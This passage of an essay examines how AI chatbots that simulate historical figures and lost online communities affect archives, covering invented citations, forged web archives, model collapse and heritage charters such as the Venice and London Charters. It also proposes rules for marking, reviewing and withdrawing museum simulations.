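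The Khmer figure probably overstates how much denial there was. Mixtral, one of the models, could hardly handle the language and sometimes replied with phrases such as "Angkor Wat". Six of its wrong answers became correct when the team repeated the test four months later. The paper's list of expected answers also gives "no" for whether the Khmer Rouge committed genocide against the Vietnamese in Cambodia, although the paper notes that a tribunal found they did. If the team marked by that list, some answers it counted as errors were correct. All five models are now out of date.

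The study is still useful for showing where a chatbot is a poor substitute for sources. The models' errors clustered in Khmer, which had the least online material of the languages tested, so a pupil who reads only Khmer has fewer other pages to check an answer against. The models answered in their own voice rather than as historical people, and the study did not test whether readers believed them. A simulated survivor who made the same claims would seem to have witnessed the events she described.

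Around 2000, people who searched for "Did the Holocaust really happen?" often got deniers' websites, partly because no reputable site addressed the question. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum expanded its online pages and worked with Google to make them more prominent. Ehrenreich and Haley Goldman ask whether a similar approach could work for language models.

### Answers without a trail

In January 1844 Darwin told the botanist Joseph Hooker that admitting species could change was "like confessing a murder". A chatbot that speaks as Darwin can repeat the remark, but it won't cite the letter, because people don't cite sources for their own memories. A reader who wants to find the original must search the roughly 15,000 letters to and from him. If the chatbot has blended several letters into a new sentence, no single letter contains that sentence.

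General-purpose chatbots also cite records that don't exist. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs a large archive in Geneva, warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots make up catalogue numbers and document descriptions. Librarians at the Library of Virginia describe long, fruitless searches for historical documents that a chatbot had said were in their collection. The library estimates that 15% of the reference questions it receives by email come from ChatGPT, according to Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*.

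It is hard to prove that a document doesn't exist. Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, told the public radio station WCMU (2026) that she can only say where she would expect to find an article and that it isn't there. The Red Cross says that chatbots cannot report a lack of information, but that is too strong a claim about the best current models, which usually admit ignorance when a test question calls for it. Still, a columnist for Information Today who had expected requests for nonexistent articles to decline reported in March 2026 that they were still arriving.

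These librarians' reports are good evidence of wasted time but weak evidence that chatbots are replacing the record, because everyone who sent a request was trying to consult it. Marcyk has also noticed more people coming to the library to verify an answer they already have. Fewer people might come to check what a simulated Darwin tells them, since its replies do not look like claims that need checking.

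A chatbot can answer questions about a collection and show the sources it used. In 2024 the Library Innovation Lab at Harvard Law School released WARC-GPT, named after the WARC format in which archivists usually save web pages. The software finds the four saved passages closest in meaning to a question, and a language model writes the answer from them. Beside the answer, WARC-GPT shows each source page, when it was saved, and the passage used.

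The lab tested WARC-GPT on 78 pages about the Indian and Russian Moon missions of 2023, using ten questions and a small model that contained information about India's mission only as a plan. When the lab asked whether the Chandrayaan-3 spacecraft had returned to Earth, the model without the pages replied that the spacecraft had crashed on the Moon. With the pages, it answered "Yes" and added that the propulsion module had returned to Earth's orbit. This is misleading because the lander and rover stayed on the Moon, but readers can discover that by opening any of the three news and science pages listed.

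RetroChat, the simulated Chinese internet user, also started from saved web pages, but its makers used them as examples of how to talk. If someone asks it how Tianya's members reacted to a scandal, its reply includes no source page or date. WARC-GPT would list pages with dates, or find little that was relevant if nobody had saved any.

In the test, WARC-GPT sometimes missed relevant passages and did not always cite its sources within the answer, although it was instructed to. The lab admits that users may struggle to tell what came from the pages and what came from the model's training. The tool is also poorly suited to comparing successive copies of one page, which is how a historian of a forum would find deleted posts. The lab presents it as an addition to ordinary search.

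People may not read the sources a simulation lists. Columbia Journalism Review cites a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked a link inside Google's AI summaries 1% of the time. Most readers ignore footnotes too, but footnotes let the few who check them catch mistakes and tell others. Readers can't do this when a simulation hides its sources.

### Forged pages and invented documents

Courts and newspapers sometimes rely on saved web pages as proof of what a site once displayed. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab runs Perma.cc, a service that preserves web pages so they can be cited. In 2023, a member of the lab tested whether ChatGPT could forge a saved page. He asked it for an "About" page from an imaginary 1998 version of the lab's website, packaged as a WARC file.

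The page looked right for 1998, although he had to give ChatGPT detailed technical instructions. Some of its code no longer worked in modern browsers, which arguably made it more believable. But the file containing it was broken. It lacked the web address that the page supposedly came from, gave the wrong length for every record and reused identifiers that should have been unique. Its hashes were placeholders. A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file's contents, and it changes if even one letter of the file changes. ChatGPT could write text that resembled a hash but could not do the calculation. It did better at altering an existing file, and on the first try it added the missing address and replaced the page's title.

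This test is now mainly of historical interest. Current models can write and run code to count bytes or calculate a hash, so a forger could avoid the faults that gave the 1998 page away. The lab had predicted that fakes would become easier to make and harder to disprove. It suggested that archives "seal and stamp" their files with cryptographic signatures. Webrecorder, which makes tools for saving web pages, has since published a specification for doing so.

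A signature can show who saved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but signing a page today that was supposedly saved in 1999 proves only that the file exists today. The Internet Archive's copies have some protection because the archive records when it visited a page, so a fake 1999 forum put online in 2026 would carry a date of 2026. Files that pass from hand to hand, such as the CompuServe messages that Pintar hopes to collect from old floppy disks, have no such independent record of their date. Anyone could now invent a convincing conversation from 1989 and claim to have found it in a basement.

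Images raise the same difficulty. Jana Keck, writing in Lee and colleagues, describes projects that use photographs of adult Holocaust survivors to generate pictures of them as children. She says institutions rarely label these images clearly, even in exhibitions. If one circulates without its caption, a viewer could easily mistake it for a family photograph.

Later models may then learn from these inventions. Hoskins draws on work by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models begin to lose improbable events, a process they call model collapse. Small groups, such as the migrant workers who wrote in Martian script, are improbable in this sense and would be among the first to vanish. But in 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoided collapse when the researchers added generated text to the original data instead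 of replacing that data. The danger therefore depends largely on whether people keep the original material and can still tell it apart from generated text.

The Virginia and Geneva reports concern requests for invented documents, and neither describes anyone depositing one in an archive. A confirmed case of archivists cataloguing a chatbot's letter as genuine would be much stronger evidence for this worry, although the most successful forgeries would be the hardest to find.

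### Paying for simulations instead of preservation

A museum director with a fixed budget may find it easier to raise money for a talking portrait than for cataloguing boxes of letters, because visitors can see the portrait and sponsors can put their names on it. After several years, the museum might have a popular simulation and a collection that nobody has repaired, digitised or described.

This is plausible, but it is hard to show that it has happened. One would need to know what the museum would have done with the money otherwise, and a sponsor who pays for a talking portrait might have given nothing to the catalogue. Building a simulation can also benefit the record. The Kurzweils digitised Fredric's papers to make Fredbot, and the digital copies would remain if the family switched the chatbot off.

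The evidence is clearer that the AI industry's demand for data is making the record harder to reach. In *Black box archive*, Smith Nicholls reports that some digitised collections have gone offline because their keepers feared that AI companies would copy them. More websites now block automated copying, which also hinders researchers and charities. Records can become unavailable for more ordinary reasons too. The Internet Archive went offline for several weeks after cyberattacks in October 2024, and Smith Nicholls could not reach research material stored there.

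Smith Nicholls contrasts these systems with Rockcliff Museum, which players built inside the online game *Wurm Online*. Objects in the game decay, so the museum's curator and other players have spent many hours reconstructing them and recording who made them. A simulated *Wurm* player could chat about the museum, but it would not reconstruct the objects or record their makers.

Downs and Unitt warn that falling visits may also undermine funding for online collections. An archive that justifies its budget with visitor numbers would then have less to spend on the documents behind the chatbot's answers.

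### Copies that send people to originals

Copies have often drawn people to the original, not away from it as the arguments above assume. Rosmarie Beier-de Haan, a curator at the German Historical Museum, made this case in a 2010 conference talk, published in ICMAH's *Original, Copy, Fake* (2018). She argues that people still want to see the *Mona Lisa* partly because reproductions of it are everywhere, since they want to see with their own eyes what they already know from pictures.

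She also describes good reasons for using copies. Some early nineteenth-century museums consisted entirely of plaster casts, which let people study sculptures they could never travel to see. For a 2010 exhibition on Hitler and the Germans, her museum owned original posters and documents but displayed reproductions because it did not want the originals' aura in the exhibition.

The *Mona Lisa* doesn't test the claim, because people may visit the painting for its fame, which also produces the postcards. Search engines and news provide better support. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite studies that found Spanish newspapers lost visitors when Google News closed in Spain, and that removing one agency's stories from Google News reduced traffic to other publishers. Another study found that discussions on Reddit, which AI Overviews often cite, attracted more comments after people saw the summaries.

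A headline makes people curious about a story, while a summary may tell them enough that they don't want to read it. A postcard of a painting shows visitors what to look for in the Louvre. A simulated Darwin doesn't reproduce any particular letter, and someone who enjoys the conversation may not learn that the letters exist. It could work more like the postcard if it ended an answer by offering the letter to Hooker. The Centre for Global Heritage and Development's *Authentic Reproductions and Ethical Fakes* reports Liselore Tissen's finding that many people said reproductions of Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring* were not the "real deal". Those viewers knew about the original and could still prefer it.

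Some communities have little or no readable record for a simulation to displace. While Tianya was offline, from 2023 to 2026, most people could read only the pages the Wayback Machine had saved. A simulation might bring those pages a few more readers. The remaining danger is that a lively simulation could give the impression that someone has already rescued the forum, so a former member with old files on a hard drive might not bother to offer them.

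### A past with too much power

Carl Öhman, who with Floridi compared digital remains to a corpse, thinks most of these worries are misdirected. In *Wherever there is AI there is memory* (2025), he argues that AI increases the past's power over people more than it cuts them off from the past.

He starts by defining data as traces left by past events. He compares training a model on these traces to refining the remains of dead sea creatures into the fuel that moves a car. He argues that when the model answers a question or identifies a tumour, the past it was trained on acts in the present, even if the answer is inaccurate. He also compares models to the gods that some early anthropologists thought grew out of ancestor worship, as the ancestors' many voices merged into one.

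Öhman's main example is the courts. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared judges to authors who each add a chapter to the same novel. Every judge must respect the earlier chapters but also decides how the story should continue. If judges rely on a model trained on earlier rulings, those rulings supply both the law and its interpretation. Öhman calls this a "tyranny of the past" and considers it a loss even if the model is accurate and unbiased, because he thinks today's judges should decide how the law develops.

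Suppose a class discussing free speech asks a simulated James Madison what the First Amendment means for social media. If the pupils read Madison's papers instead, they would have to work that out and argue about it themselves, whereas the simulation gives them a ready answer with a founder's authority. Better citations would not remove Öhman's objection, because he is concerned with who does the interpreting.

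The simulations described so far often fit Öhman's account poorly. The app's Himmler apologised like a modern public relations office, and SchoolAI's Anne Frank recommended tolerance instead of blame. In both cases, present-day companies were shaping what the dead appeared to think. Öhman grants that developers work hard to refine the data and that the machine is not a neutral channel, but he attributes a model's behaviour mostly to its training data. He also leaves open whether text written by other models counts as a trace of the past. Talkie, for example, learned to converse partly from such text.

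### What to count before and after

Archives could settle much of this by counting, provided they start before the chatbot opens. Each worry needs its own measure:

| Worry | What to count |
|---|---|
| Readers switch | Visits to the originals and requests for them |
| The trail disappears | The share of replies that a reader can trace to a real document, and requests for documents that don't exist |
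| Inventions get in | Generated items found when archivists audit new deposits |
| Money moves | Yearly spending on preservation and cataloguing, beside that of similar institutions without a simulation |

The Wikipedia study is a good model for the first of these measures. Suppose an archive opens a simulated Darwin, and monthly requests for his letters rise from 1,000 to 1,100. That looks like proof that copies lead to originals. But if requests for a similar scientist's letters, without a simulation, rose from 800 to 960 over the same months, the calculation changes:

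(1,100 / 1,000) / (960 / 800) = 0.917

Requests for Darwin's letters fell by about 8% relative to requests for the other scientist's collection. This result depends on the comparison being sound, and a new film about the other scientist would distort it.

Most collections are also too small for this method to detect a modest effect. If each collection gets about 40 requests a month, counting requests for a year before and a year after gives four totals of about 480. Chance alone would often make the final ratio differ from 1 by up to about 18%, so an effect of the size found for Wikipedia would be too small to detect. Several archives could pool their figures and open their simulations at different times, as Google did in different countries.

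A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. A museum could offer the simulation to a random half of its website's visitors and count how many in each half go on to open a letter. Schools could do the same with classes, and also check whether pupils quote the letters or the chatbot in their essays. Few people, if any, may be reading a closed forum's saved pages to begin with, so it would be more useful to count how many people search them after the simulation launches and how many former members come forward with copies of their own.

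## Rules from older heritage practice and how far they carry over

An archive can count visits and requests to see how a simulation has affected its readers, but only after the simulation opens. Its makers need rules before then about what it may say. Conservators, archaeologists, actors and oral historians have worked out honest ways to fill gaps in the record for the public. Nearly all of these methods assume that someone finishes and checks the work before a visitor sees it.

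### Restoration stops where guessing starts

In 1964, architects and conservators from many countries agreed on a charter for monuments, the *Charte de Venise 1964* (Venice Charter). Under Article 9, restoration "must stop at the point where conjecture begins", and any extra work a building cannot do without "must bear a contemporary stamp". Under Article 12, replacements for missing parts should fit harmoniously with the rest but remain distinguishable, so that the restoration does not falsify the evidence.

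The rule exists because a monument is also a historical source. If a mason carves a new capital that nobody can tell from its twelfth-century neighbours, a later historian may take it as evidence of how people carved in the twelfth century.

Italian painting conservators use a technique that meets both halves of Article 12. Since the 1940s they have filled losses with fine vertical lines, a method called *tratteggio*. The lines merge into the picture from across the room, but up close anyone can see what the restorer added. A chatbot could do something similar by giving a smooth reply and letting the visitor tap any sentence to see where it came from.

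Marking the software's additions works when most of a reply comes from the record and the software has added only linking sentences. When a simulated James Madison gives an opinion on social media, the reply contains no original material to distinguish from the additions. Applied strictly, Article 9 would allow the linking sentences and forbid the opinion.

Conservators themselves question the charter. Houbart and Dawans (2015), who studied the archives of its drafting, call it a conceptual "bricolage" that answered the problems of its time, and advise reading it for its spirit. Warsaw is the best-known exception. After German forces destroyed the Old Town, Polish architects rebuilt it, partly from eighteenth-century paintings by Bernardo Bellotto, and UNESCO put the result on its World Heritage List in 1980. Someone who wants to simulate a lost forum could fairly cite Warsaw, but the rebuilders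 documented their work, everybody knew the houses were new, and residents were restoring their own home. A company that simulates a forum may have had no connection to it.

### Marking copies

The International Council of Museums (ICOM) adopted a new code of ethics in Paris on 25 June 2026, with 85.90% in favour according to CIMUSET's *ICOM code of Ethics for Museums*. The code requires museums to mark replicas, reproductions and digital copies "clearly and permanently" as facsimiles (ICOM, 2026). The previous code already required permanent marking, but the new one mentions digital copies and explains that the purpose is to be transparent and prevent misrepresentation.

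The marking has to be permanent because copies last longer than the exhibitions they were made for. A replica sword may be displayed beside a wall label for ten years and then kept in an attic for forty, after which the owner's heirs could identify it as a replica only by a stamp on the blade.

If a museum applied this rule to a chatbot, the word "facsimile" would mislead, because a composed sentence has no original. "Composed by software in 2026" would be more accurate. A notice on the screen is also not permanent, because a visitor can copy a sentence into a message without the notice.

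Grammar is the only marker of attribution that is always copied along with a chatbot's words. Darwin wrote in a letter of 1852 that he hated a barnacle "as no man ever did before". If a chatbot reports this in the third person, a pupil who pastes the sentence into an essay also pastes the attribution, but if it replies "I have come to detest barnacles", the pupil pastes what looks like a quotation from Darwin.

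Other parts of the code apply more directly to composed replies. Museums should ensure that the information they share is accurate, well-founded and grounded in scholarship or traditional knowledge, and should make every effort to present an accurate historical record when they teach with digital tools. An invented memory in Darwin's voice fails that standard unless the museum clearly presents it as fiction. However, the code binds only ICOM's members, so it does not apply to SchoolAI or the makers of Hello History.

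### Showing how much of a reconstruction is guesswork

Archaeologists faced a closer version of this problem when they began to model lost buildings on computers. Suppose a team finds the foundations of a villa and a few roof tiles. The software draws the whole villa with painted walls, and everything in the picture looks equally certain. The Irish Times' *Picture this* quotes someone working on the problem, who asked, "How do you footnote a visual argument?"

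Denard (2012), in *A New Introduction to the London Charter*, explains that the charter began in 2006 as an attempt to make heritage visualisation rigorous. According to its *Preamble*, a visualisation should convey the status of the knowledge behind it, including the difference between evidence and hypothesis and between levels of probability. Under *Principle 4*, makers should tell users whether they are looking at the existing state of a site, an evidence-based restoration or a hypothetical reconstruction, and how uncertain it is. They should also publish a complete list of their sources and a record of their interpretive decisions, which the charter calls paradata.

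The Seville Principles adapt this to archaeology, and ICOMOS, an international organisation for the protection of monuments, ratified them in 2017. Lopez-Menchero and Grande set out a draft in *The Principles of the Seville Charter*. Under that draft, a reconstruction should show its different levels of accuracy, and where two interpretations have equal scientific support, the makers should offer both. They should show a site in decline as well as in splendour, and avoid "people who look like models". Simulations idealise people in a similar way when they present a Victorian who is always courteous or a victim who always ends on a hopeful note.

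Chatbot makers could adopt most of this now. The prompt, the name of the model, the choice of letters and the reasons for leaving some out are paradata, and a museum could publish them on a web page. Under the charter, makers should also identify guesses on which other guesses depend. In a reconstructed villa, for example, the height of the roof might depend on a guess about the height of the columns. Similarly, what a simulated Lister can know about microbes depends on the year from which he speaks.

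The duty to list every source is much harder to meet. A retrieval system can list the passages it retrieved, but nobody can tell which training texts led a general-purpose model to produce a particular phrase, and the developer usually does not publish those texts. Makers of models trained on texts from a particular period come closer to meeting the duty, since they at least know which library their books came from.

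The alternative interpretations have to come from people who know the dispute, because asking a chatbot the same question several times doesn't reliably show how historians disagree. If a simulated Darwin gives the same reason for delaying publication in 19 replies out of 20, the model strongly favours that reason, but historians could still be evenly split.

### Interpreters in costume

Staff at living-history museums wear period dress and speak to visitors as people of the past. They follow no charter as widely recognised as the Venice Charter, but their working habits serve a similar purpose.

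*When Historical Figures Speak Again, Stewardship Cannot End at Launch* (Hardaker, 2026) compares heritage interpreters with chatbots, arguing that interpreters work from researched scripts and that AI "removes the fixed boundary of the script". The article appeared in the trade magazine Museums + Heritage as sponsored content from Ailias AI, which sells conversational versions of historical figures and so has an interest in presenting them as a natural next step.

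Interpreters also improvise. At Colonial Williamsburg, visitors ask the man playing Washington questions that no scriptwriter foresaw. His improvising is usually safe because he has studied the period, generally knows when he is guessing, and can drop the character if a child is frightened or a visitor mistakes a slaveholder's opinions for the actor's own. Colleagues also hear him and correct him. The audience can see a living actor, and so shares the pretence on which the fiction defence depends.

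In 1994 Colonial Williamsburg re-enacted a slave auction, and protesters came. Christy Coleman, who ran the museum's African American programmes and played one of the people sold, told the crowd herself why the staff were doing it. A chatbot can recite a justification for a performance but cannot take responsibility for it the way Coleman could.

The practice of stepping out of character carries over well to chatbots. Makers could require the character to stop as soon as a visitor asks, through a button or a plain request, and have a different voice then answer for the museum. Testers can check this before opening by trying to make the character stay in its role after a request to stop.

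Interpreters also decline some roles. At Plimoth Patuxet in Massachusetts, staff in the English village speak as colonists of the 1620s. Staff at the nearby Wampanoag homesite wear traditional dress but speak as present-day people about their ancestors. This lets them discuss what the colonists' arrival led to, which a character living in the 1620s could not. A museum planning a Harriet Tubman chatbot can likewise choose whether it speaks as Tubman or about her.

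### Testimony that only plays back

Dimensions in Testimony, a project of the USC Shoah Foundation, lets visitors ask questions of Holocaust survivors recorded on video. The survivors answered questions on camera, and the software matches each visitor's question to the closest recorded answer. Emma Meverden reports in a 2023 student essay on museums and AI that they answered more than 2,000 questions and that three survivors sat on the board overseeing the project. At the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, guides helped visitors phrase their questions.

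In Holocaust testimony, the rule is that first-person statements attributed to a witness must be words the witness spoke. This protects the credibility of testimony, which took years to establish. Kozlovski and Makhortykh recount that in the first decade after the war, many historians hesitated to use survivors' accounts because they considered them less reliable than documents. Attitudes shifted in the 1960s, largely because the trial of Adolf Eichmann gave spoken testimony the same weight as written evidence. If a museum mixed sentences written for a witness with recorded ones, visitors would have reason to doubt both.

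A chatbot that composes its own replies cannot follow this rule, but a language model can still help a system that follows it by choosing recordings instead of writing replies. It could match questions to recordings more accurately than older software, recognise when no recording fits, and tell the visitor so in a neutral voice.

Choosing a recorded answer can also mislead, as the Nixon library found when its makers wrote questions to fit the clips. The museum could reduce the risk by showing the interviewer's original question and its date above each answer. A visitor who asked about forgiveness would then see that the survivor was answering a question about Germany.

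### Emulation

An emulator is a program that makes a modern computer behave like an older one, so that old software runs on it unchanged. The rule in emulation is to leave the original files alone and rebuild the environment around them, because converting a file to a new format can change how it looks and behaves. A good test of an emulator is whether a file does the same thing on it as on a surviving older machine.

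The artists Olia Lialina and Dragan Espenschied have used period software to display saved pages from GeoCities, a free hosting service that closed in 2009, and have published screenshots of the results. Viewers see a home page roughly as its maker saw it, including the flashing graphics, and nobody adds guest book entries in the names of dead users.

Emulation can restore the software a closed community used, but not its members, and no copy of a forum member survives to test a simulated one against. RetroChat runs on a revived MSN Messenger, where the genuine program and equipment make sentences written by GPT-4 seem more authentic. Makers should therefore keep restored software and simulated members apart. A museum could restore a forum's pages with whatever old posts it has permission to show, and put any simulated member in a separate window whose messages can never appear in the old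 threads.

### One answer, marked up

Suppose a visitor asks a simulated Darwin whether he was afraid to publish his theory, and the chatbot replies:

> I told Hooker in 1844 that it was "like confessing a murder". That July I asked Emma to spend £400 on publishing my essay if I died suddenly. I then held my theory back for fear of wounding her. Some nights I lay awake and resolved to burn every page.

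The reply is 50 words long and reads as one confession. An editor who took it apart would find this:

| Words in the reply | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "like confessing a murder" | Quoted | Letter to Joseph Hooker, 11 January 1844 |
| I told Hooker in 1844 that it was | Paraphrased | The same letter |
| That July I asked Emma to spend £400 on publishing my essay if I died suddenly | Paraphrased | Letter to Emma Darwin, 5 July 1844 |
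| I then held my theory back for fear of wounding her | Inferred, and disputed | Emma's known religious worries. Historians disagree about his motives |
| Some nights I lay awake and resolved to burn every page | Invented | None |

Four words are Darwin's, 24 paraphrase him, 11 are inferred and 11 are invented. The two letters make the rest believable, the effect Ward describes in deadbots.

Historians disagree about why Darwin took so long to publish his theory. In their 1991 biography, Adrian Desmond and James Moore stressed his dread of the reaction to it. In 2007 the historian John van Wyhe argued that Darwin had not been hiding the theory and was mainly finishing other work first, including eight years of work on barnacles.

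Under the Venice rule, the museum would cut the third and last sentences. Under the London Charter, it could keep the third if visitors could see that it was a hypothesis. But a simulated Darwin, like a simulated Ford, could hardly say that scholars disagree about his motives, so it is better for the museum to explain this in its own voice. The character gives the two facts from the letters, and then the museum adds that Darwin first published in 1858 and that some historians attribute the delay to fear and others to unfinished work. The synthetic Darwin in Pittsburgh similarly left later science to a living scientist. In an audio installation, a second voice could read the museum's sentences.

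Software can do some of the marking. It can check a quotation by searching the letters for the exact words. Checking a paraphrase requires comparing meanings, which current models do well but not perfectly. Separating inference from invention takes historical judgement, so good historians may disagree. The chatbot should not be the only check on its own sentences, since a model that has invented a detail, such as a sleepless night, may also label it a reasonable inference.

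### Van Gogh, Dalí and Madame de Pompadour

In October 2023 the Musée d'Orsay in Paris opened an exhibition on Vincent van Gogh's last months, with an installation called Bonjour Vincent. Visitors spoke into a microphone, and an animated Van Gogh replied. Jumbo Mana, a French start-up, built the installation with the help of his letters, hundreds of which survive.

Many visitors asked the simulated Van Gogh why he had killed himself. Newspapers reported that it spoke of seeing no other way to find peace and urged the visitor to cling to life. The real Van Gogh left no letter explaining his suicide, so the explanation is conjecture and, under the Venice rule, should be left out. The encouragement has a purpose, because a visitor who asks may be thinking of suicide, and under ICOM's code museums should also protect their audiences' emotional well-being. But it is strange to hear from a simulation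 of a man who killed himself. The museum could meet both duties more easily by answering out of character. It could say that nobody knows exactly why he did it, quote his last letters, and tell the visitor where to find help.

Visitors to Ask Dalí, which opened in 2024 at the Dalí Museum in St Petersburg, Florida, can pick up the receiver of a copy of Dalí's *Lobster Telephone* and ask him a question. A language model writes the answer, which is spoken in an imitation of his voice. Speech can't carry a label beside each sentence, but the absurd telephone partly makes up for this, since few people who use it will think they are talking to the painter himself.

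Any rule that relies on sources is also hard to apply to Dalí. His autobiography, *The Secret Life of Salvador Dalí* (1942), has chapters called "False Childhood Memories" and "True Childhood Memories", and readers have doubted the second as well. A chatbot could quote him exactly and still mislead a visitor about his childhood. This is why the London Charter, in *The Principles*, calls for makers to evaluate their sources as well as list them.

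In an earlier installation at the same museum, a recreated Dalí offered to take a picture with visitors and produced a smartphone. Meverden asks whether the museum was wrong to include this, since Dalí died in 1989. It seems harmless because everyone can see that the phone is out of place, so it acts rather like the contemporary stamp on a restored wall. But if the recreation gave an invented opinion about painting in a perfect imitation of his manner, nothing would show visitors that it was invented.

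The Harvard Art Museums' project differs because it began in marketing. Harvard D^3's *D^3 Associates Spotlight Series* traces the business school's research on it to conversations with the museums' marketing managers. *Harvard Art Museums Explores the Future of Audience Engagement*, by AKOOL, the company that supplied the avatars, describes an attempt to attract people who do not think of themselves as museumgoers, after the museums had made admission free. According to AKOOL, the museums deliberately kept the use of AI visible. Orfanidou reported that by the end of July 2026 the museums had not released the finished campaign or the animation of Madame de Pompadour.

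Visible AI tells visitors what they are looking at, but it does not settle another question that AKOOL lists, which is who determines what an artwork should say. Boucher painted Pompadour at her dressing table, and the portrait helped to shape how others saw her. A talking version could present the woman's own views, the image she wanted to project or the museum's views, and visitors would have no way of knowing which. Calling the project marketing does not solve this, because the public does not know which department is speaking. Under ICOM's code, museums should keep control of the content of their activities, exhibitions and publications. For Pompadour, this would mean that curators approve her lines and let her improvise only if they are prepared to answer for the results.

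### Stewards, review and withdrawal

The vendor's article in Museums + Heritage is right that responsibility cannot end on opening day. Visitors should be able to find the name and address of a simulation's steward, the person or body answerable for it. Hardaker separates legal permission, which the estate may give, from interpretive authority, which has to come from historians and curators. Interpretive authority is the right to decide which sources count and how to handle disagreements between them. The article is less convincing when it dismisses "a menu of prerecorded answers" along with unrestricted generation. Competing systems offer recorded answers, and Dimensions in Testimony has used them for some of the most sensitive conversations a museum can hold.

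The steward of a simulation should not decide alone what to leave out. Article 11 of the *Charte de Venise 1964*, which covers buildings with layers from several periods, forbids leaving the choice of what to destroy solely to the person in charge of the work. The same caution suits decisions about which of a person's letters to omit. Survivors sat on the board of Dimensions in Testimony, and a simulated forum could have former members of the original on its board.

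Review takes more reading than a museum might expect. If 200 visitors a day each hear ten four-sentence replies, they hear 8,000 sentences in total, and if 2% of those contain an invention, they hear 160 inventions a day. A curator who reads 100 random sentences has a 13% chance (0.98 to the power of 100) of finding none and concluding that there is no problem. If she reads 300 and finds none, she can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but that could still mean up to 80 inventions a day. Staff should therefore combine random reading with a fixed list of difficult questions, such as ones about Van Gogh's suicide or Ford's apology, and put them to the chatbot again whenever the supplier changes the model.

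An outside check would help. *Project to Operationalize the Seville Principles* (Frischer and Bendicho, 2025) proposes an oversight committee, a voluntary register of projects and peer review, with a seal for reconstructions that meet the standard. For a chatbot, the seal would need an expiry date, because the chatbot may run on a different language model next year, whereas a digital model of a villa will look the same.

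A chatbot's mistake is also harder to correct than one on a wall label, because the visitors who heard it have left. A museum could print each visitor a code that opens their conversation online, with any later corrections beside the replies. It should keep these transcripts only briefly and with the visitor's permission, since people tell simulated figures private things.

The museum should write its rules for withdrawing the simulation before it opens, because staff may be reluctant to close one that already draws visitors. Reasons to close it might include the chatbot continuing to invent things after correction, a well-founded objection from someone who knew the person, or a lack of money for review. Under ICOM's code, when a community asks a museum to take a sacred or culturally significant object off display, the museum should respond promptly, respectfully and openly, following a published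 procedure. Families and former forum members could have the same right to an answer, but the museum should not have to grant every request, since a dictator's heirs, for example, may object to an accurate portrayal.

After withdrawing a chatbot, the museum should keep the prompt, the sources, the name and version of the model, and a sample of replies, because researchers may want to know what the chatbot told people. If the model ran on a company's servers, there may be no way to run it again, and emulation will not help because the museum never had the model's files.

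### Guides that do not say "I"

Many of these rules would be unnecessary if the chatbot spoke as a guide rather than as the historical person. The London Charter holds that a computer visualisation should normally be used only when it is the most appropriate method available, and museums can apply the same test to first-person speech. First-person speech suits a visitor who wants to argue with Darwin's reasoning, but it adds little for one who wants to know why he delayed publication, which historians still dispute.

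ArtsJournal's *AI that turns museums into conversations* (2025) describes an imagined "Digital Twin" of an exhibition, a conversational model built entirely from the museum's own scholarship. Relying only on that scholarship is too hopeful if a general-purpose model writes the sentences. Still, such a guide can tell visitors when the evidence runs out, present two interpretations side by side and show the letter to Hooker on the screen, much as WARC-GPT shows the saved pages behind its answers. blooloop's *The Met introduces generative AI to transform the guest experience* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Museum of Art has announced two generative AI projects with Google Arts & Culture, intended to change how people discover art. Discovery is a fair test for any guide, and a museum can measure it by how often visitors go on to look at the object or read the source.

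An AI tour guide needs a steward as much as a simulated person does. Schrader (2026), in *A.I. tour guide can plug the gift shop mid-tour*, describes Guida, an app that World Retina pitched at an American Alliance of Museums showcase, with prices starting at $500 a month for small museums. It can recommend gift-shop items during a tour and track visitors. Because Guida does not pretend to be anyone, it does not attribute its recommendations to a dead person, as the simulated Laura did when she recommended a delivery company. But a visitor who asks about a vase may still not know whether the answer comes from a curator or the shop. Under ICOM's code, earning income should not compromise a museum's integrity. A steward can apply this most simply by keeping the shop out of the guide's answers.
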